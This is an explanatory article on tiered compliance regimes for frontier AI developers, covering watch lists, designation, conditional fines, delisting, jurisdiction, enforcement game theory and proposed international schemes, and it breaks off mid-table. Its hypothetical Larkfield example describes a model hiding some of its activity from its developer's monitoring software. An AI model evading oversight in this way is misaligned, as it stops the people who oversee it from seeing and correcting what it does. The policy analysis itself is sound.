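# Tiered compliance regimes for frontier AI developers across jurisdictions

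## What a tiered compliance regime is

A tiered compliance regime is a set of rules under which the consequences for a firm or state rise in fixed steps while it fails to comply and fall once it complies. Governments and international bodies have long used lists that work this way in finance, trade, auditing and fishing. In AI, the obvious targets are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. No jurisdiction appears to have created a full set of steps for them, so most of the evidence comes from the older lists and from AI laws that contain one or two steps.

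The full set has four steps: a watch list, consultation, designation and a conditional penalty. Delisting is the way out.

AI lawyers also use "tier" for a set of duties that depends on a developer's size. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes a stricter tier of Californian duties for developers with large revenues. A company enters that tier by growing, whereas it moves up a tiered compliance regime by failing to fix a fault.

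### The four steps and the way out

A watch list is a public list of firms or states with suspected or confirmed faults, and it carries no legal penalty of its own. It is meant to inform third parties, most importantly gatekeepers such as banks, cloud providers and chip sellers, whose refusal to deal with a listed party harms it. Because the listed party loses no legal right, an authority can list it early and on fairly weak evidence.

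California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has no such list. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those reports are exempt from the public-records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly report, but it will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so a bank could not use it to check whether a particular developer had missed a deadline. The legislature reasoned that details of an incident might endanger the public or hamper the response. That is a decent argument for keeping a report's contents secret, but it is much weaker as a reason to hide the fact that a developer failed to report.

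Consultation means talks between the listing authority and the listed firm or its host government, usually about an action plan with deadlines. It exists to settle errors at lower cost than a lawsuit, since many reporting failures will turn out to be disagreements about what the rule covers.

Designation is a formal legal finding that places a firm, model or state in a category with added duties or restrictions. Before designation, the authority has only published a suspicion and asked for cooperation. Designation creates obligations that a court can enforce, but it need not imply fault. Under the EU's AI Act (consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page), the Commission can decide that a model poses systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

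A conditional penalty either takes effect only if a firm fails to meet a stated condition by a deadline, or ends once the firm meets it. It is meant to make complying less expensive than not complying, which a one-off fine does poorly. SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation and applies it only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the cap is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any firm it covers. If the repair costs $5 million, paying the fine looks less expensive, at least until the Attorney General, who alone can sue, brings a second case. A penalty that runs until the repair is done grows every day the firm waits.

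Delisting is removal from the list after the listed party has met published criteria. The rest of the regime depends on it, because a firm that cannot tell what would get it off the list, or suspects that nothing would, has little reason to spend money on fixing problems.

### From a missed report to delisting

Larkfield is a hypothetical developer that is headquartered in country A, trains its models in country B and has its customers in country C. Country C has copied California's definition of a critical safety incident and its 15-day deadline for reporting one. All other dates and sums in this example are invented.

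On day 0, engineers at the data centre in B discover that a model has been hiding some of its activity from the company's monitoring software. SB 53 counts deception of this kind as a critical safety incident if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, but not if it happened in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Larkfield's lawyers decide that the episode was part of a test. Day 15 passes with no report. (New York's law would have allowed 72 hours. The EU's code of practice, by Kodama and Chen's account, ties the deadline to the harm, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen for serious harm to health or property.)

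On day 40, a safety engineer in Larkfield's office in C goes to the regulator. The regulator writes to the company and gives it 14 days to answer. On day 54, the regulator's enforcement staff place Larkfield on the watch list, based on one credible witness and the lack of a reply. The entry states the duty, the deadline Larkfield missed and the steps that would end the listing. Larkfield's bank puts a loan on hold.

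Consultation now runs for 60 days. The regulator invites officials from A, where Larkfield keeps its records, and from B, where the machine logs are. The logs show ordinary internal work. If they had shown a planned test, the regulator would have removed the entry within the week and Larkfield would have paid no fine. Larkfield files its late report on day 80 but refuses to carry out the other half of the action plan, which is to let an outside evaluator check that the monitoring works again.

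On day 114 the file goes to a panel whose members had no part in the listing. To designate Larkfield, the panel must hold a hearing and find, within 30 days, that the breach is more likely than not. The higher standard makes sense because Larkfield now stands to lose legal rights. On day 144 the panel designates the company, gives written reasons, and requires monthly incident reports. Larkfield can appeal the decision in court. It must also admit the evaluator and complete the repair by day 204, or pay $200,000 a day and be barred from selling new models in C.

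Day 204 passes, and both penalties start automatically. Larkfield admits the evaluator on day 230. On day 260 the evaluator confirms the repair, and Larkfield applies for delisting. The daily fine stops when Larkfield applies, so that the company isn't fined for the time the panel takes to decide. By then the fine has run for 56 days and totals $11.2 million. The panel has 30 days to check the evaluator's findings against the published criteria. On day 290 it delists Larkfield, and the sales ban and the monthly reports end.

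Larkfield could have got out at any point for roughly the price of the evaluator. The regime is designed to work this way, but it assumes that country C can impose a fine and a ban that would hurt Larkfield.

### Lists of firms and lists of host states

C's list covers firms, whereas a list of host states would cover A or B, much as the financial grey list covers countries with weak controls on money laundering. A firm could be listed for missing a report or breaking its own safety plan, and a state for having no reporting law, refusing to share evidence, or taking in companies that others have designated. Larkfield cannot fix the state's faults, since only A's legislature can change A's law.

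If C has only a list of firms, it has no way to proceed when a government prevents a firm from complying. Suppose B forbids Larkfield to hand over the logs. Larkfield then cannot meet the condition and is fined daily for B's decision. Its owners could also close Larkfield and open a new company in B under another name, and the regulator would have to start again from day 0.

Listing only states has the opposite problem, because every developer in A would face the consequences of Larkfield's failure to report, including those that report on time. A developer can also break the law in a country with excellent laws, and that country should not be listed. A regime therefore needs both lists to address failures by developers and by states. It should probably list the firm first, and the state only when its government is obstructive, because disputes between governments are slow and hard to undo.

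Larkfield also shows that "host state" is ambiguous for an AI company. State A has the directors and records, while state B has the machines. Dealing with a missed report is mostly A's responsibility, while dealing with a dangerous training run is B's, so a list of states would have to specify which of these duties it grades.

### Making rules abroad and enforcing them

To decide whether country C can regulate what happened in a data centre in country B, international lawyers consider separate kinds of legal power. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) distinguishes the power to make law for persons, property or conduct from the power to compel compliance with it. The power of courts to hear cases falls between the two. Each of these powers has different limits.

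A state's power to make rules is broad. The Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law that Ryngaert discusses, holds that a state may regulate whatever has a "genuine connection" to it. That connection is usually territory, nationality, national security, or an offence that all states want to suppress. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page in an online casebook, reproduces another rule from the same work, which lets a state regulate conduct that has a substantial effect within its territory. C can regulate the sale of a model to people in C because that is conduct in its territory. If Larkfield sold nothing there, but its model launched a cyberattack from B that shut down hospitals in C, the effects rule would still give C a basis to regulate.

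Cases are harder when the connection is weaker. Ryngaert questions whether clearing a dollar payment through an American bank account is a genuine connection to the United States, and he regrets that the Restatement's drafters left the term so open. The same doubt would apply to a regime that claimed jurisdiction over a foreign developer only because the developer had bought chips designed in C.

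International law also does not clearly require C to defer to A when A already regulates the same company. The US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to British reinsurers in 1993 although Britain had its own rules for them, and the EU's court declined to weigh this kind of overlap in a 1988 cartel case. Ryngaert accepts that too few states apply a reasonableness test for it to be customary law, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality imply one. In practice, a developer can owe the same report to several governments. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule. Country C could likewise accept reports made to A if A's rule is at least as strict as its own.

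Enforcement is far narrower, because a state can use its power to compel only on its own territory. Ryngaert traces this rule to the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, an international court's decision in a dispute between France and Turkey. C's inspectors cannot enter the data centre in B unless B agrees. A's courts are also unlikely to collect C's fine, since *Extraterritorial Application of American Law* (1987) notes that states typically do not enforce one another's penal, tax or regulatory rules. C can lawfully order Larkfield to do many things, but it can force the company to do them only through something or someone within C's borders.

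### Where a state can still reach a foreign developer

C's strongest hold over a developer is access to customers. C can withhold market access, meaning permission to sell there, no matter where the seller is based. Existing AI laws already use this hold. Kodama and Chen note that the EU's safety duties apply to models deployed in the EU. New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027, covers models developed, deployed or operating wholly or partly in the state, and according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, headquarters location alone does not decide coverage. The hold is weaker when the market is smaller, so a small country that bars Larkfield may only lose access to the product.

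A court in C can also seize a developer's assets there, such as bank balances, offices and unpaid customer invoices. A developer that sells over the internet may keep very little in C.

Staff are more useful to a regulator as a source of evidence than of money. Larkfield's regulator learned of the incident from an employee who could speak because C's law protected her. SB 53 likewise bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks who tell the Attorney General or federal authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the act.

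AI developers get chips, cloud services and investment from companies that can refuse to supply them. If chip designers, cloud companies or funds operate in C, its government can order them to refuse Larkfield, or publish the watch list and let them decide for themselves. Such an order can affect training runs that C's inspectors will never see, but it requires the right companies to operate in C, and few countries can count on having them.

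Frontier AI laws have so far made little use of gatekeepers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have placed know-your-customer duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act put obligations only on developers.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

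Lawmakers also have to decide which developers a regime can list, and they have mostly done this by counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The duties then fall on the company that provides the model. California applies its threshold to developers directly. A frontier developer there is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) still gave both computing thresholds as current in October 2026.

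California's compute threshold is ten times the EU's, so some models exceed only the EU's. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI counted three models above California's threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two, all based on outside estimates. If Larkfield trained its best model with 3 × 10^25 operations, it would fall under the EU's presumption but not California's law.

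Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can at least designate a model below the threshold. California has no equivalent power, but from 2027 its Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a developer is covered. For a regime that lists foreign companies, this verification may be the hardest problem. Larkfield's revenue in C will appear in C's tax records, but the logs that would prove how much computing it used are in B.

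## Formal models of listing, penalties and exit

Larkfield allowed the outside evaluator in only after the daily fine had started. Economists usually model this kind of decision as a firm weighing the certain cost of complying against the chance of a penalty.

### Becker's rule

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, a survey of environmental enforcement, gave the version for firms. Let c be the cost of complying, p the chance that the regulator detects a violation, and F the fine. A firm that cares only about expected profit complies if

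c ≤ p × F

Suppose repairing Larkfield's monitoring costs $5 million. If the $11.2 million that Larkfield eventually paid were a fixed fine, the repair would be worthwhile only if the regulator had at least a 45% chance of finding the fault.

Heyes gives several reasons why governments don't make fines enormous, even though inspectors cost money and higher fines seem to cost nothing. Legislatures cap penalties, and inspectors sometimes accuse firms that have done nothing wrong. If a mistaken accusation could ruin a company, companies will spend too much on avoiding one or stay out of the industry. This matters for AI developers because the definitions are so open to dispute. Larkfield's lawyers, for example, may honestly have believed that the model's deception was part of a test.

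Heyes also reports a finding by Livernois and McKenna that when a regulator relies on firms to report their own pollution, raising the penalty for polluting can increase pollution, because it weakens the incentive to report honestly. California's law similarly relies on AI developers to report their own incidents. It probably makes sense for AI incident laws to punish a concealed incident much more heavily than a reported one.

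Even where the law allows a large enough fine, the regulator may not impose it. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of the US Clean Air Act, estimates that in 36% of cases violating the act was profitable even after the firm had paid its fine. Penalties would have had to be four times larger to remove the gain, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could legally have asked for more in all of these cases. The estimate covers firms that the agency caught, so violation is even more attractive to a firm that also counts on its chance of escaping detection.

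### Persuasion first, sanctions later

Becker's rule has one decision and one fine, whereas a tiered regime has a sequence of steps. The best-known argument for such a sequence is in Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the broad base with advice and persuasion, moves up to warnings and fines if the firm refuses to cooperate, and can revoke the firm's licence at the top. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

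Ayres and Braithwaite argue that regulators should start with persuasion and escalate when it fails, because firms break rules for different reasons. Some misunderstand the rule, some are badly organized, and some calculate that cheating is worthwhile. A regulator that opens with a prosecution spends a lot of money and turns willing managers into opponents, but one that only persuades won't stop the deliberate cheats. Escalation deals with both groups, and it costs little because most cases end near the base of the enforcement pyramid. Firms must know that the harsher penalties at the top exist, however, or they have no reason to settle at the bottom. The approach draws on tit for tat, a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates first, retaliates against a betrayal and then forgives. Tit for tat requires two sides who expect to keep dealing with each other.

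Critics have found several weaknesses in enforcement that starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties. Some violations are too dangerous for persuasion to be the first step. A letter is a sensible response to a late report, but not to a model that is attacking a hospital network. The regulator also has to guess why a firm broke the rule, and a firm that broke it deliberately will pretend it misunderstood. Finally, if the only step above a modest fine is a ban that nobody expects the government to use, the firm has to consider only the fine.

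The most important objection to a watch list is that a firm faces almost no penalty for its first offence. It can violate until the regulator notices, comply until the regulator is satisfied, and then start again. Harrington models how much violation this produces.

### Harrington's two groups

Harrington (1988), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, tried to explain why firms often obey environmental rules even when the expected fine is lower than the cost of obeying. He proposed that regulators divide firms into two groups based on their past compliance, and inspect one group more often and punish it more heavily. A firm that fails an inspection in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm that passes in the strict group may move back.

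This simplified version has a single list, which combines the watch list and the designation from Larkfield's case. In each period, an inspector visits an unlisted firm with probability p1 and a listed firm with probability p2. If the inspector catches an unlisted firm in violation, the firm pays nothing but goes on the list. A listed firm caught in violation pays F and stays on the list, while a listed firm that passes an inspection always leaves it. Changes of status take effect in the next period. Inspectors make no mistakes, the firm knows all the numbers and cares only about expected cost, and the game has no fixed end. The discount factor β is the weight the firm gives to next period's money relative to this period's.

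V1 is the present value of everything an unlisted firm expects to pay from now on, written as a negative number, and V2 is the same for a listed firm. If the firm complies when listed and violates when unlisted, then

V2 = −c + β[p2·V1 + (1 − p2)·V2]

V1 = β[p1·V2 + (1 − p1)·V1]

If the listed firm violates for one period instead, it saves c, expects to pay p2·F, and loses its chance of leaving the list. So it complies if

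c ≤ p2·F + β·p2·(V1 − V2)

The first term on the right is Becker's expected fine. The second is the value of delisting. It multiplies the gain from being unlisted, V1 − V2, by the chance p2 that an inspector arrives to confirm the clean record, and by β because the gain starts only in the next period.

If β = 0.9, p1 = 0.1, p2 = 0.5 and F = 10, the expected fine is 5, so under Becker's rule a listed firm would comply only at costs up to 5. Subtracting the second equation from the first and rearranging gives V1 − V2 = c ÷ [1 − β(1 − p1 − p2)], which is c ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56c. The firm therefore complies if c ≤ 5 + 0.703c, which holds for c up to about 16.8. With the same fine, the prospect of delisting more than triples the highest cost at which the firm will comply.

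Delisting is valuable because an unlisted firm can stop complying. Violating while unlisted saves c immediately, and the expected loss from being listed is only β·p1·(V1 − V2), or about 0.14c. So every firm in this example violates until an inspector catches it, which takes ten periods on average. The firm then spends an average of two periods on the list, so it complies one-sixth of the time.

A regulator might accept that for late paperwork, which the firm eventually files. It is much worse for a duty such as monitoring a dangerous model, because a catastrophe could happen in any of the ten periods when the firm doesn't comply. Harrington's original model can produce better compliance because firms in its lenient group also pay a small fine, which leads those with very low compliance costs to comply all the time.

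### Adding relocation

Now suppose the firm can relocate at a one-off cost R, and that relocating permanently ends its duties and fines. R includes everything the firm loses by relocating, such as staff and customers.

At c = 15, a listed firm that stays and follows its best policy expects to pay about 44.5 in present value (2.97 × 15). If R is 30, the firm leaves as soon as it is listed, but not before, because an unlisted firm that plans to leave once listed expects to pay only about 14.2. If R is 50, it stays and complies after listing.

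A listed firm that complies never pays the fine, so the 44.5 is all compliance cost. Doubling the fine would therefore not affect whether this firm stays in the country. With R = 30, every firm whose compliance cost exceeds about 10.1 leaves once listed, and raising the fine cannot change that.

| Change to the example | Highest c at which a listed firm complies | Share of time such a firm complies | Lowest cost of staying, once listed, if c = 15 |
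|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 1/6 | 44.5 |
| Fine of 20 instead of 10 | 33.7 | 1/6 | 44.5 |
| p2 of 0.9 instead of 0.5 | 47.4 | 1/10 | 28.5 |
| p1 of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 9.1 | 1/2 | 50.0 |

In the third row, inspectors visit listed firms in nine periods out of ten. A complying firm gets off the list faster, staying costs 28.5, and a firm with R = 30 no longer leaves. But because it spends less time listed, it also spends less time complying. In the last row, inspectors visit unlisted firms as often as listed ones. Firms with low costs now comply half the time, but delisting is worth less, so a firm with c = 15 no longer tries to get off the list. It violates in every period and pays an expected 5 a period, worth 50 in total.

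R depends heavily on what the law applies to. If it applies to offices in country C, R is the cost of moving them, and if it applies to sales there, R is the value of C's customers. The size of R for a real developer can't be derived from the algebra and has to be estimated from evidence on firms' actual moves.

The model also assumes that owners cannot shed a listing by starting a new company. *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages* (Leisten and Vreugdenhil, 2026) analyses Texas environmental rules that offer a partial solution to this problem. When inspectors find a violation at one plant, they can increase future enforcement at other plants with the same owner. This lets a regulator aim scarce inspections at bad owners, provided that compliance costs are similar across an owner's plants. An AI regulator could likewise attach a company's record to its owners, if it could identify them.

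### How well the model predicts behaviour

*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) tested Harrington's scheme on 114 Purdue undergraduates playing for small sums of money. Each student chose repeatedly between complying and violating. Inspectors caught 20% of violations in the lenient group, where the fine was 50, and 50% in the strict group, where it was 300. After each period there was a 90% chance that the sequence continued, which has the same effect as β = 0.9.

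The most useful comparison is between two treatments in which complying cost 200, well above the strict group's expected fine of 150. A student who passed an inspection in the strict group had a 90% chance of leaving it in the first treatment and a 10% chance in the second. The model predicts that everyone in the strict group complies in the first treatment and that nobody complies in the second. In the experiment, 63% of choices were compliant in the first and 19% in the second. The fine, the cost and the inspection rate were identical, so the higher chance of leaving roughly tripled compliance. This is good evidence that the delisting rule affects compliance, at least among students with a few dollars at stake.

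The students did not switch as sharply as the model predicted. Cason and Gangadharan explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but fewer when mistakes cost more. Risk aversion did not help explain the results. Students in the lenient group behaved much as predicted, with an 89% violation rate in the treatment that gave good odds of leaving the strict group. A firm with a legal department might follow the theory more closely than a student would, and would then also take more advantage of being in the lenient group.

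Harrington's result also depends on what the regulator knows. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, points out that Harrington assumed identical firms whose compliance costs the regulator knows, and shows that the result may fail without those assumptions. An AI regulator would have trouble estimating these costs, since only the developer really knows how much a safety measure delays its training.

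Other economists have changed the rules for joining and leaving the list. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, worked out the two-group scheme that needs the fewest inspections. The regulator moves firms into the strict group at random and lets them out only when they pass an inspection. That could work for a confidential inspection schedule, but a government could hardly defend a public watch list of companies chosen at random. A scheme by Greenberg, which Cason and Gangadharan describe, adds a third group for habitual offenders, which firms can never leave. It can cut violations dramatically if inspectors are always right. If they occasionally accuse an innocent firm, every firm eventually ends up in the third group and the regulator has to inspect them all again. This is a strong argument against permanent listing in a field where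 inspectors are still learning what to look for.

*Regulatory dealing revisiting the Harrington paradox* offers a rival to Harrington's explanation, suggesting that the EPA tolerates violations in some contexts to obtain more compliance in others. If so, a regulator that overlooks a violation may be bargaining, and a published table of automatic penalties would take away something it can bargain with.

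Some of the apparent compliance may be an illusion. Heyes cites a 1979 US government audit that found only 3% of the pollution sources the EPA counted as complying with air standards actually complied. Official compliance rates mostly show that nobody has proved a violation, so an AI regulator should be equally careful about what it infers from an absence of incident reports.

### Threats that work and threats that nobody believes

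A firm that expects a penalty may comply before regulators impose it. This is a serious problem for anyone who studies penalties by looking at those imposed.

Studies of imposed fines can understate how often enforcement works, because the fined firms are the ones for which complying was most expensive or the threat least frightening. For example, a regulator might threaten to fine 100 developers, of which 70 comply before the deadline and six more comply after being fined. A study of the 30 fines would find a success rate of 20%, although 76 of the 100 developers complied. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, made this argument about economic sanctions in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003). Governments that would give in to sanctions tend to do so when threatened, so the sanctions that are imposed are mostly the difficult cases.

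Some of the 70 would have complied without any threat, so the true effect is smaller than 76, but the records of fines are not enough to calculate the difference.

Penalties also influence firms that are not penalized. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that fining one industrial plant made the regulator more credible to every plant in its jurisdiction, and that the other plants responded nearly as strongly as the fined one. A study of only the fined plants would miss most of the effect.

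All of this assumes that the firm believes the regulator's threat. The firm will usually judge the threat by predicting what the regulator would do if the firm refused to comply, so a penalty is less credible when it would do more harm to the country imposing it. Suppose country C threatens to ban Larkfield's models, but C's hospitals depend on them. If Larkfield refuses, C must either disrupt its hospitals or back down. Larkfield can predict that C will back down, so it has no reason to comply.

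In the worked example, a firm that thinks there is a 50% chance that the regulator will collect the fine treats the fine as 5 instead of 10. This halves the highest cost at which it complies when listed, from 16.8 to 8.4. If the firm sees no chance of collection, the limit falls to zero, because leaving the list is worth nothing when there is no fine to avoid.

Gatekeepers can fill this gap, which is the formal case for a watch list without legal penalties. If the regulator never fines anyone but banks charge listed firms 5 more per period, a listed firm will comply at a cost of up to about 11.8 to regain its normal loan terms. The firm can expect banks to impose the charge because they are protecting their own money, whether or not they care about AI safety.

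A regulator can make its threats more believable by choosing penalties that do little harm to its own country, or by making penalties automatic, as country C did with Larkfield's fine, which started on day 204. It can also impose a penalty that does its country more harm once, to convince other developers that its threats are real, which the results from 2005 suggest would work. Shimshack and Ward (2018) argue that a given threat costs the regulator more to maintain against frequent violators, because it has to keep imposing sanctions to remain credible. Threats are therefore least likely to change the behavior of a developer that often breaks the rules and whose products the country needs.

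### Models built for AI

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models AI regulation as an evolutionary game, in which players copy whichever of their peers are doing best. The game has populations of users, developers and regulators. Users either adopt an AI system or don't, developers either build it safely or cut corners on safety, and regulators either enforce the rules or avoid the effort of doing so.

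For developers, the result is close to Becker's rule. They benefit from safety if its cost is less than the punishment multiplied by the share of users who adopt AI and the share of regulators who enforce. In the simulations, safety has a cost of 0.5 and the punishment is 1.5, so if every user adopts AI, developers benefit from safety only when more than a third of regulators enforce.

In the basic game, regulators receive funding whenever users adopt AI, whether or not the rules are enforced. Enforcement costs money, so regulators always do better by not enforcing the rules, however severe the punishment for developers is.

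Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. The first gives regulators a reward for catching unsafe developers, and in some runs it produces an endless cycle. Regulators enforce while there are violators to catch, but once developers become safe, the rewards stop, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe developers return. This problem seems inherent in paying inspectors for each violation they find.

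The second remedy gives users information about each regulator's reputation, so that they adopt AI only under regulators that enforce. A slack regulator then loses its funding. If enforcement costs 0.5 and funding is 4, the result is widespread trust, enforcement and safe development. If enforcement costs 5, more than the funding, safe development does not take hold. The remedy's success depends heavily on the assumption that regulators' funding comes from user adoption, since a regulator paid from general taxation would lose nothing if users stopped adopting AI under it. The idea still carries over to a list of host states, which would publish this kind of information about reputation.

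The game has no list of developers. Each encounter starts afresh, so a developer has no record and nothing to gain from delisting. Alalawi and colleagues also note that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules, a possibility their model leaves out. They suggest a future version with several regulatory "islands", where developers move to islands with friendlier rules and regulators copy the more successful ones.

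In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues gave the same payoffs to language models. One agent played the user, one the developer and one the regulator, and they could not communicate. All three ran on the same model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Mistral Large. They played single games and ten-round series, with cheap and expensive regulation, and with and without information about the regulator's reputation.

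In single games, reputation information made the GPT-4o agents more trusting and compliant, but it made the Mistral agents stop trusting and complying, even when the cost of regulation was low. Over ten rounds, the GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while the Mistral agents became less cooperative early on and then recovered. When Buscemi and colleagues gave the agents personalities, such as a cautious user or a strict regulator, the two models' agents behaved more alike, and usually none of them trusted or complied.

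Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the agents mix the payoffs with impressions of real regulators from their training data. This would explain why the models differ, but it also makes the results hard to use. If replacing one language model with another reverses a policy's effect, the experiment provides evidence about the models but very little about regulation. Buscemi and colleagues also list the omission of relocation as a limitation.

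A third model, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022), treats regulation as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. If the regulator leads, it picks the rules that minimize risk given how a profit-seeking firm will react, and if the firm leads, it picks its business strategy knowing how the regulator will respond. Zhang and colleagues want firms to lead in ordinary civilian uses such as shopping recommendations, where mistakes do little harm, and regulators to lead in military and safety-critical uses. Alternatively, the lead could pass to the regulator once a system exceeds a set level of capability, which resembles the computing thresholds in current law.

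Zhang and colleagues offer only a framework and compute no equilibrium, so the framework doesn't determine how large a fine should be or how long a listing should last. They sketch a version in which the regulator commits to a policy and the firm then makes a series of decisions. Harrington's listed firm faces this kind of problem, since it knows the inspection rates, fines and exit criteria in advance. A regulator that publishes the steps of a tiered regime moves first in the same way, provided that developers believe it will follow its rules. To cover a foreign developer, the sketch would also need to add relocation to the firm's choices, which now run from investment and research to deployment.

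## Proposed international designs for AI

A country that regulates alone can lose developers to countries with looser rules. Several researchers have designed regimes for many states at once to prevent this. Nobody has implemented any of these designs, so they help identify what an international regime would need but are not evidence that one would work.

### Certifying states

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states rather than firms. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI. Each state would then write the standards into its own law, and its regulator would supervise domestic developers. The IAIO would monitor whether each state's laws and oversight meet the standards.

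States would want a certificate to avoid trade restrictions. Certified states would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state, and they could also refuse to sell that state specialized chips. After some lead time, the IAIO could make these bans a condition of certification, so a state that didn't impose them would risk losing its own certificate. This condition addresses a common problem with treaties, which is that each government hopes others will do the enforcing. Trager and colleagues point out that governments would instead have to act together to avoid enforcing this one.

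If country B, where Larkfield trains its models, had no law on reporting incidents and failed certification, country C would block Larkfield's models even if Larkfield had done nothing wrong. Larkfield could regain access to C by moving its training to a certified state, so relocation would now push developers towards stricter rules. C would also have to block a car from a fourth country if the car's designers had used a Larkfield model, and it is hard to see how customs officers could tell that they had.

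The IAIO borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation and shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering. In each of these fields, an international body sets the standards and national authorities apply them to companies. Trager and colleagues think this would suit states with leading laboratories better than international inspections, because outsiders would see fewer industrial secrets. However, the IAIO would have to rely on national regulators, who may be reluctant to find fault with their own country's most valuable companies.

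Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the IAIO can start work only when enough states agree on minimum standards, and that a small group of states may have to begin alone and recruit the others later. The IAIO would leave out military AI, where they expect slower progress. A government might try to use the monitoring to gain access to another country's technology, or use certification as a political weapon, so they call for safeguards against both. Import bans also raise questions under international trade law, which they discuss in an appendix.

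### Pausing development

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would require anyone developing a model above a set computing threshold to accept audits of the model, information security and the company's governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Crossing the threshold would not itself be a violation, just as entering California's stricter tier is not.

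The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set the threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a 10,000-fold range. Some add a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory could train models. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge also prohibits all development above 2.5 × 10^25 operations, which would rule out the model that Larkfield trained with 3 × 10^25 operations in an earlier example.

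It is even less clear what an auditor would have to find before the network could order a pause. Britain's AI Security Institute has said that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also report Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, it may answer questions about biology without being able to help an amateur make a weapon. Righetti would therefore design tests that could persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts could make such a weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to produce positive evidence of safety.

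The outcome of most cases would depend on how this dispute about the burden of proof is resolved. If the network has to prove danger, it will rarely have enough evidence to pause anyone. If developers have to prove safety with today's tests, few can, and the network would have to pause nearly every developer above the threshold. A watch list would help, since it needs less evidence than a pause.

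### Withholding chips

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an international agency to monitor national rules on frontier AI, backed by a Secure Chips Agreement. The agreement would do for advanced chips roughly what the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. States without certified rules could not import these chips. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects that officials can count, and few companies can make the best ones.

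A draft treaty associated with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a similar rule. Its Article VI, *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, would let members sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to outsiders. Chip sales between members would normally be approved, but the draft treats equipment more cautiously because a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Its imported chips would be obsolete within a few years, but its factories could go on producing new ones. The same concern applies to rewards for compliance in general, since some are harder to withdraw than others. Country C can end Larkfield's market access at any time but could not take back a factory.

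Export controls have limits even when no chips are smuggled. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the existing American controls provide no way to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, or to stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing through the cloud. Chips that metered their own use would help, but by an estimate Ansari cites, manufacturers would need between 18 months and four years to develop them and another four years to get enough of them into use. Ansari warns that after those five and a half to eight years, chipmaking may no longer be concentrated enough for the plan to work.

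### The designs compared

The newest of these proposals appeared in November 2026 on *Just Security*, an online law and policy journal. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier* (2026), argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit.

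Blank cells in this table are open questions, not confirmed omissions.

| | State certification | Conditional treaty | Secure Chips Agreement | *Just Security* model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | IAIO checks states, national regulators check firms | Network of AI safety institutes | International agency | Independent auditors |
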